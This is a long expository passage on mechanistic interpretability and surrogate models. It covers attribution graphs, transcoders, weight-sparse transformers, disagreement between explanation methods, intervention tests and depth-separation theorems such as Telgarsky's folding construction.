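If a feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a later feature is 0.5, the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Holding attention and scaling fixed makes everything between two directly connected features linear, so there are no interactions to divide among features, as there can be with Shapley values.

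A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then manually group features with similar roles.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to a group that promotes "Austin". The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the network seems to use both the two-step inference and the shortcut.

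The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original network. They fixed the groups and their labels before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the network named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". That answer would be unexpected from a network that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

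The method can also find procedures that are hard to guess from the output. For 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku shows one route that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9, which combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the network returned 98, as if adding 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the network returned 91. The graph therefore predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

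### How well the graphs match the network

Error nodes mark where a graph's explanation breaks off. They influence later nodes, but nothing in the graph leads into them and nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues measure the damage with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a reader can trace all the way back to the prompt, without ending at an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit by counting how much of each node's immediate input comes from something other than an error, with more weight for the more important nodes. They give these scores for a sentence that ends in "telephone":

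| Substitute for the MLP layers | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so most of the difference probably comes from the length of the paths. If 80% of each node's input is free of errors, a reader can trace 64% of the influence through two steps but only 41% through four. These figures describe a single prompt, but the cross-layer design also had a clear advantage on average over a larger set of prompts.

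Neither score tests whether the original network works as the graph indicates. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and measured how the later features changed in the original network. The sizes of these changes had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

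That is good evidence that strong connections in the graph tend to be strong in the network, but it is weaker than it looks because some of the agreement is automatic. As Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, when attention is held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost entirely from the arithmetic of the method. The real test is whether an effect continues to a third feature and then to the output. The correlation also measures agreement in the order of the effects, not in their exact size.

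Published graphs also overrepresent the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the network does.

### Why 50% and 98.7% are not comparable

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied language models that store facts about a user between conversations. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, they report much higher agreement, with a replacement model matching the original on 98.7% of next tokens.

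| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18-layer research model | Qwen-3 0.6B, an open model with 28 layers |
| Substitute | Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features in all | Per-layer transcoders, 163,840 features each |
| Prompts | Varied text, limited to correct predictions with under 80% confidence | Fixed templates for writing, managing and reading memories |
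| Agreement | 50% | 98.7% |

The prompts could account for most of the gap. Each of Mao and colleagues' templates ends with the opening of a structured record, which leaves few sensible ways to continue. In the template for managing memories, the network only has to choose one of four commands (add, update, delete or none). Two models can agree on such a choice even if their internal numbers differ a lot. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, had removed the tokens on which the original model was most confident.

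Mao and colleagues also don't say whether the replacement model kept the error terms of the local version, which would push agreement towards 100%. Their sample was small, with 50 prompts for each of the three tasks, so 98.7% is 148 out of 150, and the 97.3% they report for two larger models is 146 out of 150. Testing on their own prompts was right for their purpose, which was to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason they found no sign of certain computations in the smallest model. Finding out which transcoder imitates its network better would require testing both on the same kind of text, with the same rule for selecting tokens and the same treatment of errors.

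### What fixed attention leaves out

Because the local model copies its attention patterns from the original network, an attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that features for the earlier "Sally" promote the answer, but not how the network selected that token out of all the others. Similarly, when Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the network had picked out 1945. They say this gap makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

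Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filled part of the gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The attention score between two tokens is a sum of products, with one factor from each token. This lets the researchers divide the score among pairs of features, one from the token receiving information and one from the token that might supply it. In the multiple-choice question, they found that the network attends to options with an active "correct answer" feature. When they weakened this feature on option B and added it to another option, the network's answer changed.

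The new method also has drawbacks. If each token has 100 active features, a single attention score involves 10,000 feature pairs. Explaining why a token received attention may also require explaining why other tokens received less, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such competition by hand. They also replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders to keep track of which attention layers carried the information. Sparse autoencoders rewrite the residual stream as a few active features but do not imitate the MLP's computation, so the connections through MLP layers are no longer linear and may therefore hold only for the prompt under study.

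### Neurons reconsidered

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) suggests that neurons are more useful than the case for transcoders assumes. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. This alone made a poor replacement model, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear correction to each layer's output, their replacement model of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, matched the original's next-token probabilities more closely than a transcoder replacement did. The result also held for other models.

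The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, so some of the detail they capture seems not to affect the network's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma models, such features account for more than half of all feature activity, and the researchers doubt that the remaining features reflect the layer's own structure as well.

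Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder when weakly active. Neurons also miss narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, and the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. So corrected neurons may be better for building a replacement model with accurate predictions, but finding a specific concept may still require a transcoder.

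### Networks trained to have few connections

Another way to get readable parts is to train a network that has them from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using transformers, the networks of attention and MLP layers behind nearly all large language models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This helps because a neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

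Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

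One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. That signal determines which mark the network predicts.

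Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the network would then close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and predicting an error that nobody had seen is a harder test than matching known outputs. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

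*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It finds that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these sparse models, but far fewer in a small dense model.

The disadvantage of weight-sparse models is the amount of computing they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Even in their small models, the circuits for harder tasks included parts that served several purposes.

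### Bridges to an existing network

A weight-sparse model trained on its own is an interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends, but it doesn't explain any other network. Gao and colleagues made such a model a surrogate for an existing dense network by training it together with bridges between the two. There is a bridge before each attention and MLP layer, with an encoder that converts the dense network's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

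During training, the sparse model must learn to predict text well, and the bridges must learn to translate activations accurately in both directions. Mixed runs, which start in one network, cross a bridge and finish in the other, must also match the dense network's output. This ties the two networks together at every layer, whereas ordinary distillation compares only their final outputs.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a dense network with four layers. In the sparse model, they found a value that recorded whether the opening quotation mark was single or double. They gave both networks text that began with a double mark, changed the sparse model's value to indicate a single mark, and carried the change across the bridge to the dense network. The dense network's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a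 colon, had a weaker effect.

The experiments show that changes chosen in the sparse model can steer the dense one in the expected direction, but not that the dense network computes the value in the same way. The evidence, which the researchers call preliminary, comes from two simple tasks and from values they picked by hand. Since a sparse copy of a whole frontier model would cost too much, they suggest training one only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

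### Planning ahead

Replacement models have already produced findings about how networks change with size. One concerns planning, in which a network represents a word before outputting it and writes the preceding words to lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features at that point and switched on features for "green", the last word changed. The same intervention at any other point in the line had no effect.

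Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used per-layer transcoders to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it outputs the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest was right in more than 80% of the cases that needed "an", and the other two scored in between.

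In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and strengthened other features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the planning features by five often corrected the mistake, even in the middle-sized models. Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly. When they held all other features fixed, most of the effect disappeared, so it depends mostly on intermediate steps. An output-only surrogate could have captured that larger models choose "an" more often, but not that they do so partly because they represent the coming noun.

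Planning over a whole line was much rarer. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of couplets, and the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time. The models often represented the rhyming sound in advance, but even the large ones seldom chose the earlier words of the line to fit the last one. This negative result is less certain than the positive one, because a transcoder may have no feature for the planned word. Lindsey and colleagues mention the same possibility for the Haiku model, in which they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

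Mao and colleagues used replacement models to find out why a model with a memory had given a wrong answer. The model might have failed to store a fact, overwritten it later, or failed to use it when answering. They switched off the features typical of each operation in turn and attributed the error to the operation whose features affected the answer most. On 193 failures of an 8-billion-weight model, this method identified the right operation 76.2% of the time. A language model given only the record of inputs and outputs did so 73.1% of the time, a difference of about six cases.

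## Does matching the outputs show how the model works?

Suppose a lender's model refuses every applicant who has missed a payment and approves everyone else. The lender also sends a warning letter to every customer who misses a payment and to nobody else, and its records show both the missed payment and the letter. A surrogate that uses only the letter agrees with the model on every record, so its fidelity is 100%, but it gives the wrong reason for the refusals. A customer who trusted it might get the letter removed from their file, and the model would still refuse the loan.

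| Missed payment (A) | Letter (B) | Occurs in the records | Target model | Surrogate using B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | No | Never | Refuse | Approve |
| No | Yes | Never | Approve | Refuse |

Many other surrogates match the records perfectly too. With 1 standing for "yes" and for "refuse", the target model is f = A, and every formula of the form

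g = wA + (1 − w)B

gives the same outputs on the records, whatever the value of w. Ridge regression, a common fitting method that keeps the squares of the coefficients small, would settle on w = 0.5 and blame both features equally. The explanation then depends on the fitting method, and more records of the same kind would not help.

An analyst who can run the target model can rule out the surrogate that uses B by testing one invented applicant with a missed payment (A) and no letter (B). LIME and Kernel SHAP create such combinations whenever they vary features independently. The analyst must still decide whether to credit the letter for the information it carries. If 20% of applicants have missed a payment, the baseline is 0.2 and a refused applicant's output is 1, which leaves 0.8 to divide between A and B. Filling in missing features independently gives A a Shapley value of 0.8 and B a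 value of zero. Filling them in with values that fit the known ones gives each feature 0.4, because anyone who knows B also knows A. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that correlated features can cause this kind of disagreement even when the model contains no interactions.

Testing a model on invented inputs can show which features affect its output, but not the steps it uses to compute that output. For example, two programs can compute the rule "exactly one of A and B is true" in different ways. The first checks whether at least one is true and whether both are, then combines the answers. The second checks for A without B and for B without A. The programs agree on all four possible inputs, so each has perfect fidelity to the other, yet they compute different intermediate values. Comparing outputs therefore cannot measure mechanistic faithfulness, which depends on those intermediate values.

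### Different explanations of one prediction

Nobody knows the right explanation of a real model in advance, so researchers often compare explanations with one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

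Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients (the slopes of the model's output). The results varied greatly with the type of data.

- For a network trained on COMPAS records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that they tended to put the features in opposite orders.
- For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared each method's top 11 words. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of these words in the same position.
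- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches. Two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

They also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. In 86% of the responses about how to resolve the conflicts, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

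These conflicts do not prove that any of the methods is wrong. Only LIME and Kernel SHAP fit surrogates, and the six methods measure different things, much as 0.6 and 0.7 were both correct for the borrower with two problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline and the way a method simulates a missing feature. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements all at once. However, some conflicts may come from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six methods on language classifiers for bias toward certain words or positions. A method that always gives extra weight to the start of a sentence would disagree with the others for reasons unrelated to the model.

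Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are right, because two methods can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains a network partly to make explanation methods agree, without judging which explanation is right. Users of such a network would see fewer conflicts between explanations but could not treat the agreement as independent confirmation.

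Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the explanation method fixed and varied the model. The study trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 data sets, then compared the models' Shapley values on the test cases where all five gave the same yes-or-no answer. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' Shapley values was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions between features, which trees can represent but linear formulas cannot, and argues that more data would not close it.

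The models made the same prediction in each case, but they could have assigned different probabilities and would have made different predictions in other cases. Each explanation may therefore be right about its own model. The result matters for surrogates because a linear surrogate and the tree ensemble it approximates are the same kind of pair. On census data, boosted trees and a logistic regression made the same predictions about whether 200 people had high incomes. The trees' main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor who used such a regression as a surrogate could wrongly report that the trees relied heavily on sex.

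### A close match that misses the network's advantage

Someone may also use a surrogate to find out what a network has learned about the world, for example why it predicts medical costs better than a simple formula. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested this use with the linearity score, which is the R-squared between a network's outputs and those of the best linear surrogate. A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs exactly. For a network that had learned the curve x × sin(x) between −4 and 4, the score was about zero. The curve is symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and predicts only the average.

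On records of medical insurance costs, the score for how closely the surrogate matched the model's outputs was 0.92, which most analysts would consider a good match. But the surrogate predicted the actual costs poorly.

| Model | R² on the actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The network outperformed the ordinary linear formula by only 0.09, so a surrogate could lose that whole advantage by missing a small part of the network's behaviour. The surrogate did worse than the ordinary formula, which was fitted to the costs rather than to the network's imperfect outputs. Anyone who studied the surrogate to find out what patterns the network had captured would have learned less about costs than from the ordinary formula.

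On Californian house prices, the surrogate's fidelity score was about 0.65 both for districts with middle incomes and for the tenth with the highest incomes. But the surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle-income group and more accurately in the high-income group, where the network did badly.

Eshbaugh's experiments cover only three data sets, small networks and linear surrogates. They also examine how the surrogate relates to the data, so they do not show whether the surrogate used the network's internal steps. An auditor who wants to know how an insurer's network sets prices, including its mistakes, can still use a surrogate that predicts costs badly.

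### How a substitute layer can go wrong

A surrogate inside a network has to match the network at every layer, which rules out many wrong mechanisms. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting programs. Many programs can sort a list, but two that had to hold the same values in memory after every step would probably be the same program. Still, Olah constructed a case in which a transcoder, one such surrogate, learns the wrong mechanism within a single layer.

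The target layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. A transcoder trained on random lists learned units that did almost exactly this. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of the inputs were the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed an extra unit that detected this list and produced the whole output. Training penalised active units, so using one unit instead of three reduced the penalty. The output was correct, but the target layer has no unit for that list and processes it like any other.

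The difference shows up in the layer's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. In the target layer, the first output responds only to the first number, but with the memorising unit it also responds to the second and third. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorising unit disappeared, although some of the remaining units were slightly off. Olah describes these results as very preliminary, and they come from a toy problem.

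*Sparse Transformer* (2026) also used a network with known features. A transcoder reproduced a layer's output with 1% error, but its features had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees (1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles). A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465. This supports using transcoders over autoencoders, but it also shows that a transcoder can reproduce outputs almost perfectly with features that differ considerably from the true ones. Matching every layer protects less against a wrong account of the network's steps when a transcoder can write to several layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes such transcoders matching a network's behaviour while replacing several of its steps with one.

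### Features that survive retraining

If a transcoder's features belong to the network, a second transcoder trained from different random weights should find them too. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature from the second run. They used the same kind of comparison to find features that match a single neuron.

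| Features in the transcoder | Features that recurred | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

At most sizes, more than half of the features that recurred in a second training run were close copies of neurons. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only doubled the number of recurring features, so about 98% of the features in the largest transcoder had no counterpart in the second run. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not retrain the 13 openly available Gemma, Qwen and Llama transcoders in which they had found many neuron-like features.

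The slopes of the transcoder's output support the same conclusion. Its Jacobian, the matrix of these slopes, had a similarity of about 0.3 with the original layer's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-like features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only 0.05. In one of the two training set-ups, many of these other features had also stayed close to their random starting weights.

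The other features may still be real, because a network may represent more features than a transcoder has room for, and two runs could each find a different subset of them. Transcoders trained with the second set-up also had many recurring features that did not match a neuron. In a test with the Russian word for "red", features that combined two to four neurons responded to the colour more cleanly than any single neuron did. Still, a researcher who interprets a feature that appears in only one run should have other evidence that the network uses it.

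When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared replacement models, corrected neurons matched the network's outputs better and transcoders matched its activations better. The two measures of fidelity therefore rank the same substitutes in opposite orders, and neither measures whether a substitute follows the same steps as the network. One reason for the difference in rankings is that the correction was trained partly to match the network's outputs, whereas transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct layers. An advantage of the pruned version is that its units are parts of the original network.

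### Readable circuits that the network does not use

These problems can also arise with Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse networks, even though researchers read the circuits directly from the weights. Researchers find a circuit by pruning the network down to a few parts. The pruned network is itself a surrogate for the whole sparse network, and it can do the task differently.

A later replication tested this on three simple language tasks. Weight-sparse networks again tended to have smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked readable. But four results suggest that the circuits did not show what the networks were doing.

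The replication first tested whether pruning would find a circuit for a task the network had no reason to have learned. The real task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and about 10 parts were enough. The nonsense version required "is" after male names and "when" after female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, because removing the right combination of parts had created a new behaviour.

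Some circuits also omitted important steps. In the full network, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned network, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked, but only because its remaining parts responded to little other than names.

Pruning could also change a part's role. One part separated questions from statements in the pruned network but not in the full one. Another responded to male names in the full network, but after pruning it responded to female names, with the opposite sign.

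The last result shows the same problem as the lender example. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and in all the examples used for pruning the two names had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full network was right on 81% of new sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 fitted the examples well, but many of these produced circuits that relied on the second name and failed almost completely on the new sentences.

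The evidence counts against the pruning method but leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful. The replication also usually set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. The evidence for their bracket-counting circuit is stronger than a good score after pruning, because they used the circuit to predict an error that the full network then made.

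### Splitting the weights

Another approach is to rewrite the existing weights in a more readable form, without training a separate substitute. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a path that combines a few inputs into one number and writes that number to a few outputs. The method chooses A and B to keep hAB close to hW for typical inputs h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights. In tests on one matrix at a time, it matched the accuracy of transcoders while using less than 1% of the data, and its circuits needed fewer connections.

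The rewritten network still only approximates the original. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the errors accumulated and they had to retrain the nonzero weights. Retraining reduced the prediction error from 3.90 to 3.44, about the same as that of a network trained to be sparse from the start (3.45). They scored each circuit against the rewritten network, so the scores apply to the original only to the extent that the two networks work the same way.

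Even an exact rewriting would not identify the network's real units. If W = AB, then W also equals (AR)(R⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix R, and each choice of R gives different paths. Yan and colleagues tested two kinds of exact factorisation, one using random directions. Both needed more connections than the sparse version for the same task. This is a good reason to prefer the sparse version for reading, but it does not show that the network computes along those paths.

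One small experiment altered the original network's weights, using a path to change the completion of "The opposite of up is". The edit increased the preference for "down" over "left" and had little effect on seven unrelated prompts. The path was therefore useful for controlling the original network, at least in this case.

### Testing mechanisms by intervention

Defenders of surrogates inside networks reply that they do not rely on matching outputs alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that researchers call a transcoder faithful when its outputs match the original's, a test that cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always give the same outputs. But it also notes that Lindsey and colleagues used the transcoder to find features, then measured the effects of changing them in the original network. When the researchers replaced the Texas features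 with California ones and the network answered "Sacramento", they confirmed a prediction that a good match on ordinary prompts could not have tested.

In the work on cross-layer transcoders, the predicted effects of changing a feature were reasonably accurate a few layers later but much less accurate after many layers. Most of the intervention experiments also changed whole groups of features and tested only the direction of the effect, so they support a coarse description of the mechanism better than a detailed one.

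Passing an intervention test does not always identify a single mechanism either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute whether exactly one of A and B is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each allowed several interpretations.

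They also tested two candidate algorithms for the task with interchange interventions. Suppose an algorithm uses the intermediate value "at least one is true". For the input A = 1, B = 0, this value is 1. Replacing it with the value from A = 0, B = 0 should change the algorithm's output from 1 to 0. The researcher copies the activity of the corresponding neurons between the same two runs of the network and checks whether its output changes the same way. Both algorithms passed every test, each at several places in the network.

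The test becomes almost meaningless if researchers can match an algorithm's values to neurons in any way they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted mapping can align any algorithm with any network. In its experiments, even networks with random weights scored almost perfectly. Those networks had learned nothing, so the high scores must have come from the mapping. Testing on new data did not expose the problem, because the mappings worked there too.

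Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple mappings, usually linear ones. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one had yet found a variable in a large pretrained language model that needed a non-linear mapping, although there were examples in small networks. So the restriction is reasonable for language models, but it remains an assumption. Transcoder features satisfy the restriction because each one writes a fixed pattern into the network. Lindsey and colleagues had also labelled their groups of features before they measured any effects.

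Removing parts of a model is a weaker test than changing them in a predicted way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP layers, were similar across examples of a task but also largely the same across tasks. Removing these large-component circuits damages performance without showing what is special about the task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

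### Choosing a test for the claim

Each test supports a different claim, and a surrogate can pass one and fail the next.

| Test | Claim it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs agree on existing data | The surrogate predicts the target model on similar data | Which features the target uses |
| Outputs agree when correlated features vary separately | The target responds to these features in this way | The steps between input and output |
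| The surrogate reconstructs each layer | The values after each layer are about right | Whether the same units produce them |
| Features recur after retraining | They are not an accident of the random start | Whether the target uses them |
| Removing a part damages the task | The task depends on that part | What the part does |
| Changes to the original network have the predicted effects | The part plays the proposed role in the cases tested | Whether another mechanism predicts the same effects |

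Not everyone needs the strongest test. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model, so several explanations can be acceptable at once. The lender's finance department could use the surrogate based on letters to forecast next month's refusals, as long as letters still follow missed payments. A refused customer needs to know which feature to change, and so needs a surrogate that the lender has tested on applicants with only one of the two features. An engineer who plans to alter a network's internal parts needs evidence from interventions on the network itself, because a part that exists only in the surrogate can't be changed in the network.

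## Can a simple model keep up as networks grow deeper?

A surrogate small enough to read may be unable to match even the outputs of its target. Parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is a clear example. The earlier problem of the odd number of switches, which additive models could not solve, was a small case of it. A small network can compute parity exactly for 20 bits. For two bits a and b, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, so two neurons can replace a pair of bits with a single bit of the same parity. The first layer turns 20 bits into 10. Later layers turn 10 into 5, 5 into 3, 3 into 2 and 2 into 1, using one neuron to pass on any unpaired bit. The five layers have 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2 neurons, or 40 in total.

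A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 1,048,576 leaves to do the same, one for every possible string. If a tree checks at most 19 bits on every path, at least one bit is still unknown at each leaf. Half the strings that reach that leaf have an odd number of ones, so either answer is wrong for half of them. On random strings, such a tree agrees with the network only 50% of the time, the same as a tree that always answers "odd", even though it may have as many as 524,288 leaves. A tree that checks all 20 bits on some paths can do better, but only on the strings that follow those paths. For example, a tree that checks every bit for half the strings and guesses for the rest agrees with the network on 75% of strings, and it needs 524,289 leaves.

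But a person can work out parity by reading along the string and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1, so parity rules out small trees and linear formulas but not every readable surrogate. Parity doesn't require a deep network either. A single hidden layer of 20 neurons can add up the bits and turn the total into a zigzag that is 0 at every even number and 1 at every odd number. Showing a gap between deep and shallow networks requires a function that is hard for shallow networks to compute.

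### Folding the input

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, built such functions by folding. The basic fold is the tent map:

m(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

The tent map rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Two neurons can compute it. If two more neurons in the next layer apply the same map to the result, the graph has two peaks. A third layer makes four peaks, and ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, make 512. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the small number of neurons needed to the network's reuse of one small module.

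Neurons placed side by side add bends to a graph, whereas extra layers can multiply them. Trees are limited too, because along a line a tree's output has at most one constant stretch per leaf. The ten-layer graph crosses the height of ½ 1,024 times, so it alternates between low and high over 1,025 intervals. For a tree with 100 leaves that tries to predict which intervals are high, Telgarsky's counting argument gives

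share of intervals on which the tree is wrong throughout ≥ ½ × (1 − 2 × 100 ÷ 1,025) ≈ 0.40

Telgarsky's main theorem generalises this. For every whole number k, some network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons differs by at least 1/64, on average, from every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ neurons. It differs by at least as much from every decision tree with up to 2 to the power k³ nodes, even if the tree's splits test weighted sums of the inputs. For k = 3, the network has 62 layers and 93 neurons, but even a tree with 134 million nodes differs from it by at least 1/64 on average. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier result of Telgarsky's for classification. On certain problems, a network with 2k layers of at most two neurons each makes no errors, while a shallow network misclassifies a constant share of the examples unless its size grows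 exponentially with k.

The theorem guarantees one hard network for each k, which Telgarsky designed to be hard. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) argues that functions that are hard in this way need not be pathological. But a network that could represent a heavily folded function might never learn one.

### How much folding trained networks do

A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions according to which neurons are on, and within each region it computes a single linear formula. The ten-layer folding network has 1,024 regions, and the maximum number grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked how many regions ordinary networks have. For N neurons and d inputs, with N larger than d, they proved that the average number per unit of volume in a network with random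 weights is at most

(T × N)ᵈ ÷ d!

T depends on how steep the neurons' responses are and how their thresholds are spread, and it stays moderate in networks stable enough to train. The formula does not include the number of layers. Along a line (d = 1), the number of regions roughly equals the number of neurons, so an ordinary network with 20 neurons would have about 20 regions.

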